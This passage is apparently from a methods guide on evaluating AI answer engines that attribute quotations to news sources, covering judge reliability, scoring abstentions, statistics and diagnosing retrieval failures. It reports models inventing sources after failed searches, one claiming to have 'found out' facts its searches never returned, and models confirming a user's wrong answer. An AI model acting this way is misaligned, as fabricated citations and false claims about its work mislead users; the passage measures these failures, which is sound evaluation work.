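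To find out whether GPT-4o or the original assessor was right when they disagreed, the researchers gave 537 of the disputed pairs to another person, who agreed with GPT-4o on slightly more than half of them and with the original assessor on about a third. The researchers conclude that a language model can be a reliable alternative to a human assessor. The evidence for this is limited because it depends on one additional person, who disagreed with GPT-4o on nearly half of those pairs.

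Both GPT-4o and the human assessors made mistakes. GPT-4o confused police with security specialists, overlooked information at the end of sentences, and gave partial credit when a passage merely had a similar theme. Human assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One chose "no support" even though the passage gave the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19, exactly as the answer did. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew instead of on the passage.

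Researchers have studied language models more extensively as judges of relevance. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises a large comparison that used UMBRELA, an open toolkit for judging relevance. The system rankings were close to those from reference judgments, though labels for individual documents can differ. In earlier work on Brazilian Portuguese collections, the rankings matched for nDCG and MRR but not for precision and recall in the first ten results. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites tau values of 0.8 and higher for rankings based on model judgments. According to *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), models are often more consistent with themselves than people are, although a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake.

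Other researchers object to replacing human judges entirely with models. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) describes their view that model judgments are not good enough to serve as the ground truth for a reliable test collection. One objection, which *LLMs as Assessors* also reports, is that models often miss fine distinctions in relevance. Another is that models overrate documents, which is the subject of *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026).

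The two sides partly have different uses in mind. If the aim is to rank systems, a judge that is too generous to all of them may do little harm. But a baseline gap depends on whether each answer is right, and the measured error rate falls if the judge accepts bad citations. A language model may also make the same errors as the engine it judges if the engine is built on a similar model. In the disputed pairs, Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the human assessors.

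TREC still uses human assessors. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) credits NIST's assessors with the manual judging, and Soboroff and Awad maintain that evaluation requires human judgment. They also announced AutoJudge, a 2026 track for testing automated and semi-automated methods.

A quotation test has little need for a language model as judge, since a program can find the passage and a person can tell the original from a copy. For open questions, *LLMs as Assessors* proposes a compromise in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and people judge the rest. The tester should also have people judge a random sample of the confident cases, without showing them the model's labels, because a model can be confident and wrong.

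## Scoring wrong answers, refusals and chance variation

Once the cited pages are graded, the tester can classify each answer as right, wrong or abstained. To score the answers, the tester has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. Scoring also requires some statistics, because another 200 quotations, or the same ones tested an hour later, would have given somewhat different results.

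### Rates for three outcomes

Suppose an engine gets C items right, gets W wrong and abstains on A, out of N items that all have a source. Three rates are useful:

- Accuracy is C / N, the share of all items that the engine got right.
- Attempted accuracy is C / (C + W), the share of its answers that were right.
- The wrong-answer share is W / (W + A). Of the items the engine did not get right, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

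The table gives invented results for two engines on the same 200 items.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Abstained | 10 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Attempted accuracy | 53% | 67% |
| Wrong-answer share | 90% | 33% |

Engine A has the higher accuracy, but engine B has the higher attempted accuracy. Either rate can mislead by itself. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise an engine's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward guessing in this way. A search tool does not remove this incentive, because a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention when the search finds nothing.

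Attempted accuracy has the opposite flaw. An engine that correctly answered its easiest item and declined the other 199 would score 100%. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore pairs attempted accuracy with coverage, the share of items the engine answers. Coverage is 95% for A and 60% for B.

Papers define "hallucination rate" differently, so readers should also check the formula. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* it is W / N, which would be 45% for engine A. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical AI systems, it is the wrong-answer share, which would be 90% for the same engine.

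The same table shows how a paid product can give both more right answers and more wrong ones than a free product. Suppose B is the free version and A the paid version. In this invented example, the paid version answers 70 more items but adds only 20 right answers, a success rate of 29%, so the upgrade is less attractive than its accuracy suggests. The Tow Center found that Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 also gave both more right answers and more wrong ones than their free counterparts.

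Differences in abstention can be much larger than this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, although it made nearly four times as many errors. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, two small models each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but one answered 30.0% wrongly and the other 58.7%.

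### Choosing a penalty

To rank engines by a single number, the tester can give one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and minus L points for a wrong answer:

Score = C − L × W

Engine A scores 100 − 90L and engine B scores 80 − 40L, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer as a fraction of the credit for a right one. A is ahead if L is below 0.4 and B if it is above. When one engine has both more right and more wrong answers than another, their order changes where L equals the difference in right answers divided by the difference in wrong ones. For o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, that is 4.6 / 56.0, or about 0.08, so GPT-5-mini is ahead unless the penalty is very small.

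Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose L. The tester first decides on a confidence threshold t, the probability of being right above which an engine should answer. The penalty is then t / (1 − t). This works because an engine that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) × L points from answering, which is more than the zero points for abstaining only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

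Under this rule, the penalty depends on how likely a source must be to be right before the user would rather see it than "I couldn't find the article". Someone who is curious and will click on the link anyway might accept 25%. The penalty is then 0.33, and engine A is better. An editor about to print the attribution might want 90%, which makes the penalty 9. A then scores −710 and B scores −280, so an engine that refused every question would be better than both.

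Choosing any penalty for wrong answers involves a judgment about what the user needs, as Kalai and colleagues accept. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the question, the application and the user, but they consider this impractical to measure. In an example from their 2026 paper, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity. Using plain accuracy involves such a judgment too, because it sets the penalty L at 0. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, sets L at 1, which suits a user who wants an answer only when it is more likely right than wrong.

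The tester can avoid imposing one view of how much wrong answers should count by publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, along with the penalty per wrong answer at which the engines' ranking flips. If partly right answers count as wrong, ChatGPT had at most 66 right answers and 134 wrong ones in the Tow Center's second test, and Copilot had 16 and 80. Copilot moves ahead of ChatGPT when the penalty rises above about 0.9. With a penalty of 1, ChatGPT scores −68 and Copilot −64.

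Testers must also decide whether to tell the engine about the penalty. When Kalai and colleagues (2026) stated a penalty of 1 in the question, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models they tested, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, scored below zero. Stating the penalty is fairer to the engine, but the researchers acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a test of what users get should leave the penalty out of the question.

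### Hedged and partly right answers

An answer such as "This appears to be from Time" names a source but expresses some doubt. A workable rule is to mark a hedged answer like this right or wrong according to the source it names, and to report separately how many right and wrong answers were hedged. Counting hedged answers as abstentions would let an engine avoid every penalty by adding "appears", while ignoring the hedges would give it no credit for a useful warning. As before, an answer that reports finding no source is an abstention unless it then presents a guess as fact.

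Counting answers that express doubt as abstentions may not change the result much. ChatGPT expressed doubt in 15 of its 200 answers in the Tow Center's second test. Even if all 15 were wrong, counting them as abstentions would reduce the number of wrong answers only from 134 to 119, or from 67% to about 60%.

People should read the doubtful cases themselves. *MedMemoryBench* detects refusals by searching for typical phrases, such as statements that the information was not found. In a quotation test, that method could count "I found no exact match, but this is from the New York Times" as a refusal, even though it confidently names a source.

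A tester can also ask the engine to state how confident it is and calculate a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.36 if the engine stated 60% confidence and 0.90 if it stated 95%. The Brier score is not enough on its own, because an engine that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would get a perfect 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues combined it with a score for correctness to train models to judge their own uncertainty. Asking for a probability also makes the question less like one a user would ask.

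The simplest way to handle partly right answers is to grade the article and the link separately and base the main outcome on the article. An answer with the right article but a dead link then counts as right, with the link marked as failed, and an answer with the right newspaper but the wrong article counts as wrong. Half points are less satisfactory because an engine that named the right newspaper 200 times without ever finding the article would score 50%, the same as engine A. *AA-Omniscience* puts partly correct answers in a separate category, which at least lets readers apply their own rule.

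### Null items and solvable items

A tester can use null items to detect an engine that always answers and solvable items to detect one that always refuses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tester adds 100 null items to the 200 solvable ones.

| | Right on solvable items | Abstained on solvable items | Abstained on null items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| Engine B | 40% | 40% | 80% |
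| Engine that always refuses | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A refusal from engine A is therefore almost no evidence that a source is missing, while a refusal from engine B is some evidence.

The tester should report the two kinds of item separately, because a combined score depends on how many of each the test contains. With 100 null items, engine A responds correctly to 35% of all items, and the engine that always refuses responds correctly to 33%. With 300 null items, the figures would be 24% and 60%.

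A test made only of null items has a similar problem. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a stress test of 100 questions on which abstaining was always correct, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would have scored perfectly. The study also included answerable questions. A method that stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering without evidence also made them decline 10% of these.

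### An interval for the error rate

ChatGPT's 134 wrong answers out of 200 are an error rate of 67%. If the excerpts were independent random draws, the standard error, which measures how much the rate typically varies from sample to sample, would be:

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 200) ≈ 0.033

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 60.5% to 73.5%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for proportions, is about 60% to 73%.

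This interval accounts for chance variation in the researchers' sample of excerpts and in ChatGPT's answers. It does not account for grading mistakes or later changes to the product, and it applies only to excerpts that pass the same Google filter.

### Testing the gap between engine and baseline

The engine and the search baseline answer the same items, so the tester should compare them item by item. McNemar's test does this using only the items that exactly one system got right. In the invented example of 300 articles used earlier to compare a filter with a control, the baseline alone was right on 80 items and the engine alone on 45. The other 175 items, which both got right or both got wrong, give no evidence about which system is better.

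If the systems were equally good, the 125 items would split between them like coin tosses, at about 62.5 each. The test measures how far the real split is from that:

(80 − 45)² / (80 + 45) = 1,225 / 125 = 9.8

By chance, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of 9.8 or more about 0.2% of the time. The baseline's lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, though its size is less certain. The gap is 11.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 18.9.

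Pairing helps most when the two systems fail on the same items. If the baseline alone had been right on 40 items and the engine alone on 5, the gap would still be 11.7 points, but the test value would be 27.2 and the interval would shrink to about 7.5 to 15.8. When very few items are answered correctly by only one system, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability directly. An 8 to 2 split is not decisive, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance 11% of the time.

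McNemar's test is meaningless if the tester used the baseline to select the questions. On the 200 items that the baseline solved, all 80 disagreements favor the baseline by construction. The test statistic would be 80, which is very large, but an engine that is better than the baseline overall could produce the same result.

### Ten articles from each publisher

The calculations so far treat every item as independent. But the Tow Center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, and a blocked crawler or a licensing deal affects all ten of a publisher's articles. An engine that fails on one of them is probably more likely to fail on the others. Each extra article from the same publisher then adds less information than one from a new publisher.

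The usual correction multiplies the square of the standard error by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of items per publisher, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two items from the same publisher. With ten items per publisher and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 200 excerpts give about as much information as 105 independent ones. ChatGPT's interval then widens to about 58% to 76%, or to about 54% to 80% if the correlation is 0.3.

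The correlation between an engine's results on excerpts from the same publisher is unknown, and one publisher's score is weak evidence of it. ChatGPT identified only one of the San Francisco Chronicle's ten excerpts. But an engine with an independent 33% chance of identifying each excerpt would, by chance, identify one or none of the ten for about two publishers in 20.

A tester with the full data can estimate the uncertainty without knowing the correlation. The tester can draw 20 publishers at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, take all the items from each one drawn, and recalculate the error rate or the baseline gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval that allows for the clusters, though it will be rough with only 20 publishers. For a new test, it is better to take two articles from each of 100 publishers, which reduces the factor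 from 1.9 to 1.1 at the same correlation.

Evaluations of language models often skip this correction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for clustered items and paired comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites work showing that corrected standard errors can be more than three times as large as uncorrected ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another recent study found that typical reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

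### Repeated runs

An AI engine can also cite different sources each time it is asked the same question. Several studies in 2026 measured this variation, mostly to help companies track how often AI engines cite them. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources two answers share by the number of distinct sources across both. If two answers cite five sources each and share three, their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

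In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent about 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to three engines on nine consecutive days. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) ran 100 queries twice at the same time on Google's products. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 80 queries 20 times each in ChatGPT and recorded the pages it retrieved, including those it did not cite.

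| System | What the study compared | Typical overlap | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Sources returned | 0.78 | *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* |
| Google AI Overviews | Sources returned | 0.66 | *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* |
| Gemini | Sources returned | 0.46 | *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* |
| Perplexity | Sites cited | 0.50 | Sielinski |
| OpenAI's SearchGPT | Sites cited | 0.33–0.40 | Sielinski |
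| Gemini | Sites cited | 0.29–0.31 | Sielinski |
| ChatGPT | Pages retrieved | 0.29–0.30 | Jiang and colleagues |

In Jiang and colleagues' study, more than 40% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for a query appeared in only one of the 20 runs. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports the lowest overlap, with two runs of a research agent typically sharing about 1% of their citations. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) shows that overlap also depends on the query. Between 34% and 95% of the references in a first report from Asta, an assistant that finds scientific papers, appeared again in a second.

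These figures probably overstate the variation in a quotation test, because a quotation has only one suitable source, while a question about the best running shoes has many. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time, but answers to objective questions were more stable than answers to subjective ones. None of these studies used quotations, so a tester has to measure the variation directly, for example by running 50 of the items five times each.

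For estimating an overall error rate, new items are at least as useful as repeats. If ChatGPT had the same 67% chance of error on every excerpt, five runs of 200 items would narrow the interval from plus or minus 6.5 percentage points to 2.9, as much as 1,000 independent results would. If it always gave the same answer to the same excerpt, the extra runs would not narrow the interval at all. Repeats can still help when items are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that comparing systems on the same items and averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

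A tester who wants to know which source an engine usually names for a particular passage needs to repeat the query. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified the item that most often came first if it was far ahead of the next. If the two were close, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. Since a user usually sees only one answer, the tester should average the results over all runs rather than count a test item as right because one run succeeded.

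Disagreement between runs can also be a warning sign. Kalai and colleagues (2026) had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%, and its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%.

The baseline needs repeats too, because even Google Search returned somewhat different sources for the same query. Spreading the runs over several days may add little at first. In *Don't Measure Once* (2026), answers from within 24 hours had an average overlap of 0.32 to 0.43, about the same as answers from different days. The engines change more over longer periods. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined how often the engines cited different pages of the same website. About two thirds of the variation between pages was repeatable within a two-week period. Ten weeks later, the share that still matched was 29% for Gemini,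 14% for ChatGPT and zero for Perplexity.

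## Telling confabulation from retrieval failure

When an answer engine credits a quotation to the wrong article, the search has often failed and the model has also made up the source. After a failed search, the model can confabulate a source, but it can also abstain. A tester therefore needs to measure both how often the engine misses the target and how often it names a wrong source after a miss.

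### Two rates

The table gives an invented record of one engine's answers to 200 quotations, all of which have a source.

| What the engine did | Items | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not search | 30 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Searched but did not fetch the target | 50 | 0 | 35 | 15 |
| Searched and fetched the target | 120 | 108 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 108 | 72 | 20 |

The engine missed the target on 80 of the 200 items, so its miss rate is 40%. It named a wrong source on 60 of those 80, or 75%.

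A second engine fetches the same pages and does equally well when it has the target, but it abstains on 70 of the 80 misses and names a wrong source on the other 10 (12.5%). Both engines get 108 items right, an accuracy of 54%. If the search baseline gets 150 right, the baseline gap is 21 percentage points for both engines, even though the first gives 72 wrong answers compared with 22 for the second.

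The wrong-answer share (78% and 24%) separates these two engines but doesn't show where their errors come from. A third engine might miss only 40 targets, naming a wrong source for 20 of them and abstaining on the other 20, but also name a wrong source on 52 of the 160 items where it had the right page. Its totals would match the first engine's, with 108 right, 72 wrong and 20 abstentions. But the first engine mostly needs to find more of the right pages, or abstain when it hasn't found them, while the third needs to identify the right passage in pages it already has.

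The share of wrong answers combines three numbers:

Share wrong = m × q + (1 − m) × e

Here m is the miss rate, q is the rate of wrong answers after a miss, and e is the error rate when the engine has the right page. For the first engine, the formula gives 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.36, or 72 wrong answers out of 200.

A tester can use the formula to compare repairs. If the first engine missed half as many pages and otherwise behaved the same, it would get 144 items right and 46 wrong. If it instead abstained as often as the second engine, it would still get 108 right but only 22 wrong. Which repair is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

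The second rate is less certain than the first because it rests on fewer items. With 60 wrong answers after 80 misses, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 84%. If an engine missed only ten targets, the tester would learn almost nothing about what it does after a miss and would need null items, where every search is bound to miss.

The tester needs to decide in advance how to record two cases. In the first, the search lists the right page with a short preview, but the engine doesn't open it. The tester can count the target as fetched only if the engine retrieved the page's text, and record separately how often the page was only listed. In the second, the engine names the right article from memory without having fetched it. The invented record contains no such items, but a real one may, and they need their own column.

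### What engines do after a miss

The second rate is easiest to measure when the tester controls the index and can remove the right pages. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) did this with 21 million Wikipedia passages in *Search Engines Never Say No*. For each question, they deleted the articles containing the answer so that no search could return it. The search tool still returned its usual five passages, so the model had to detect that none of them contained the answer.

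The table shows how six models responded to 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last column comes from runs in which the tool returned a short message that it had found no reliable results.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory | Abstained when told of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 79.0% | 4.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 69.6% | 5.8% | 99.6% |
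| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 52.9% | 41.6% | 2.7% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 94.2% | 5.1% | 0.8% |

The remaining runs ended without a final answer. The percentages of wrong answers are upper limits, because the scoring program sometimes marked a right answer as wrong when it was worded differently.

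For the two Qwen models, much of the problem was that the tool did not report when a search had failed. Once it did, they almost always abstained. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed. They answered from memory and were often right, which is useful for general knowledge but would not help with a quotation from last week's newspaper. Instructing Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence worked better, raising its abstention rate to 21.4%.

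Search-R1 is a small model trained to search with rewards for exact answers. In 72% of its wrong answers after such a message, its reasoning included a finding that its searches had not returned. In one case, four searches each returned only the message, yet the model wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes's father was.

The model's training is a likely cause. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that training another small model by the same method cut its abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued about tests. Across the models in *EchoSpec*, deleting the primary evidence raised abstention rates by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

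These results support measuring the two rates separately. Every model in the table missed every target, yet the rate of wrong answers ranged from 35% to 94%.

### Reading the search log

To find out why an engine misses pages, a tester can start by reading the record of what the engine searched for and what came back. The tester can then change one part of the system at a time and rerun the same items.

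*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) recommends recording the queries, the ranked results, the pages the system opened, the exact passages that reached the model, the reason it stopped and the final answer. The tester can use these records to fill in a table like the invented one above and see whether a miss came from not searching, a poor query or poor results.

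In their own experiments, they gave two open models questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark of 830 difficult questions, and put a wrong answer into the conversation before the search began. Qwen3.5 repeated the wrong answer on ten questions and Nemotron on 21. For eight of Qwen3.5's ten, the search had returned a page with the right answer, but the model had opened only three of those pages. Nemotron's searches had not returned the right page for any of its 21. The errors look the same in the finished answers, but Qwen3.5 mostly needed to open more of its search results, while Nemotron needed better results.

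The researchers then placed the right page at the top of the first list of results, but the models opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. A tester who counted every listed page as fetched would have recorded no misses.

A log shows which passages reached the model, but not which ones it relied on. Wallat and colleagues found that a model can cite a page it did not use.

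### Forcing a search

If the log shows that the engine answered some items without searching, the tester runs those items again and makes it search. Some developer interfaces have a setting for this. In a consumer product, the tester can only add an instruction such as "search the web first". If the engine now gets an item right, its first answer was probably wrong because it had not searched. The tester should also repeat the question without the change, because some answers will improve by chance.

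If a forced search fetched the target for 20 of the 30 unsearched items in the hypothetical record, the decision not to search would account for 20 of the 80 misses. The other 60 would need another explanation.

By a rough estimate, skipped searches can explain at most 6 to 12 points of the 19-to-25-point gap in Kale's test of recently changed facts. The rest must come from what the models searched for, what they got back or how they used it.

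According to Columbia Journalism Review, live searches cost more and take longer, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions need one. Wired called ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture "expected behavior" because the model's training data ended in September 2024. The Tow Center's researchers disagreed, since ChatGPT answered correctly two days later. They consider it a product defect when a tool doesn't search for the answer to a simple question about current events, because the companies advertise live search as the remedy for old data.

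Perplexity's answer to the same question was worse in one respect because it told the user that no "credible reporting or official records" supported the premise and that any such claims probably came from misinformation. An engine cannot establish that without checking current news. The system that allocates searches may have caused the miss, but the claim about what reporters had found was a separate error. If the answer had said "I have not searched for recent news", it would still have missed the news but would not have confabulated.

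### Switching search off

The next run repeats every question with the search tool off to show what the model can answer from memory. If the engine gets an item right with and without search, the right answer is not evidence that its search works. If it names the same wrong article both times, the name probably came from its training rather than from a page it fetched.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) included such a run in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a test of chatbots on the news. On 14 days in February 2026, they asked each of six chatbots a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions, with five options each, about that day's BBC News reports in six languages. Of the 12,600 responses, 88.1% were correct.

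Without search, accuracy on the English-language questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. The models clearly depended heavily on search, but they still chose the right option 51% to 61% of the time without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. They knew enough about the people and places in the news to make good guesses. A quotation test with no options to choose from makes it much harder to guess correctly.

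The size of the drop alone does not measure the quality of the search. In Hindi, where all six chatbots did worst, turning off search lowered GPT-5's score by only about 15 points. GPT-5 did about as well from memory in Hindi as in other languages, but its search added less.

### Replacing the retriever

A tester who can choose the search tool can keep the same model and change the retriever, the part of the system that finds pages. If the model then answers more questions correctly, the old retriever was part of the problem.

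*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches texts by meaning. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |

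With the same models, the better retriever also improved the citations. The share of GPT-4.1's citations that pointed to a document with relevant evidence rose from 37.0% to 58.5%. A bad citation can therefore result partly from poor retrieval.

The BM25 scores probably understate how well a word search can perform. Meng and colleagues later ran BM25 on short passages from the same collection and more than doubled another model's score. Changing the retriever also changes how the model searches, since a model that gets better results may search less or write different queries.

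Changing the retriever in two stages helps show why a search missed its target. First, the tester sends the answer engine's queries to a different search engine. If the target appears, the original index or ranking was at fault. Then the tester sends the full quotation to the original search engine. If the target appears, the answer engine's query was at fault, perhaps because it kept the subject of the passage but dropped the exact words. For the 60 misses left in the invented record, this could separate the pages that the index lacked from those that a better query would have found.

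Returning more search results may do little to improve accuracy. When Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from five to 20, the share of correct pages that the search returned rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only an estimated 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

### Supplying the correct page

In the last run, called the oracle condition, the tester gives the engine the correct page along with the question. Retrieval cannot fail, so any remaining errors come from reading the page, answering or citing.

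When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the documents with relevant evidence, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.58% when it had to find them with BM25. People checked the questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents contained the answers. GPT-4.1 could evidently read and combine the documents, so most of its errors with BM25 came from not finding them.

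Combining runs can show a tester why a model fails. Qwen3-32B scored 3.5% with BM25, 10.4% with the better retriever and 83.25% with the documents supplied, so it could use good evidence when it had it. The better retriever helped little because the model averaged fewer than one search per question, according to the log, on questions that usually need many.

The oracle condition is easier than real use because it leaves out the misleading pages and skips the step in which the system selects text to show the model. In the ordinary runs, cutting each document to 512 tokens removed the answer from every relevant document for 13.5% of the questions, so a model could fetch the right document and still not see the answer. GPT-4.1's score with the better retriever rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents.

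Newer systems have closed most of this gap. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark with three programs for running its searches. It scored 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9%, so with the best program it did about as well by searching as GPT-4.1 had done when given the evidence. All three programs searched the same passages and differed mainly in how they selected and presented the text. Retrieval is still hard in larger collections. With the best program, GPT-5.4 answered only 51.3% of another set of questions, which involved searching six million Wikipedia articles.

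In the oracle condition, where the model is given the decisive passages, a tester should turn off the search tool. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron these passages but left search on, and in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer. With the same passages and no search tool, it was right 89% of the time. Earlier messages can also interfere. In another experiment, Nemotron had no search tool and was given pages containing the answer. It answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, but only 40.3% when the user insisted on a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. Each item should therefore start a new conversation, and the question should not suggest a source.

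### Right answer, wrong citation

An engine can also fetch the right page and give the right answer but cite something else. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) call this citation failure and distinguish it from response failure, where the answer itself is wrong. Suppose a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on March 28, 2004. If the model answers "1960", that is a response failure, and no citation could support the answer. If it gives the right date but cites an unrelated document instead of the one about the capital, that is a citation failure.

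The CiteControl benchmark gives a model about 20 documents that include the necessary evidence, so retrieval cannot fail. It scores citations only on the questions the model answered correctly. Including wrong answers lowers the citation score. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the necessary documents overall, but 76.1% on the questions it answered correctly.

When a single document contained the evidence, nearly all the models with at least three billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time, and GPT-5.2 always did. Citation failure was common when the answer depended on two to four documents. GPT-5.2 cited only 87.0% of the necessary documents in these cases, even on questions it answered correctly. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer and left out those that led to it.

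Finding a quotation resembles CiteControl's easy single-document questions, since one page contains the exact words. If a large model receives the passage, it will probably cite the right page. So when the log shows that the system fetched the target but the engine cited another article, the tester should first check whether the passage reached the model, since the system may have cut that part of the page. CiteControl's single-document questions used short texts, though, so errors may be more common with full web pages.

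### Working without a log

The list of citations is only a partial substitute for a log, because it leaves out pages that the engine used without citing them. A tester can still approximate most of the runs:

- Ask the engine to search, and compare the answers with repeats of the original question.
- Turn search off in the product's settings, if it has such a switch, or use the same company's model without a search tool.
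- Paste in the text of the correct article, mixed with several articles on the same subject, and ask which one contains the passage.
- Search for the subject of the passage in an ordinary search engine. If the article that the answer engine wrongly named appears near the top, it may have come from a search. This is weak evidence, because the answer engine may use another index.

The retriever is the one part of a finished product that a tester cannot replace. The closest alternative is to give the company's model the tester's own search tool through the developer interface, as Kale did, but this tests the model rather than the product.

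Without a log, the two rates are also harder to estimate. The tester can calculate the share of wrong answers but can't separate those caused by misses from those caused by errors of reading. Null items help because the engine is certain to miss on them. The rate of wrong answers on null items is a reasonable estimate of the second rate if the passages resemble the real ones. Invented links also reveal some confabulation.

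### Causes inferred from answers

Suzgun and colleagues tried to identify causes without access to the companies' search records. They had three language models classify each of the 1,497 wrong responses and used the majority label.

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: found little or nothing relevant | 581 | 38.8% |
| Source divergence: used a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
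| Answer formatting: had the right information but gave an unusable answer | 137 | 9.2% |
| Inference override: preferred its own reasoning to the evidence | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| Misread the correct source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

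The researchers conclude that finding the right source is the main difficulty, because the first two types make up 71.5% of the errors and misreading the correct source accounts for only 3.3%. GPT-4.1's result with supplied documents on BrowseComp-Plus also supports this conclusion.

The exact shares are less reliable. All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. For the remaining 141, each judge gave a different label, so a fixed order of priority determined which one was used. No human checked a sample, and the researchers advise treating the counts as approximate.

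The two largest types, "source divergence" and "retrieval failure", are particularly hard to tell apart. Source divergence includes cases where a model lacked the article and reconstructed a speaker's claim from general knowledge, which is closer to confabulation than to using a different source. The researchers' description of retrieval failure includes models that found another story about the same subject and answered from it, which sounds like source divergence. The combined figure for both types, 71.5%, avoids this problem.

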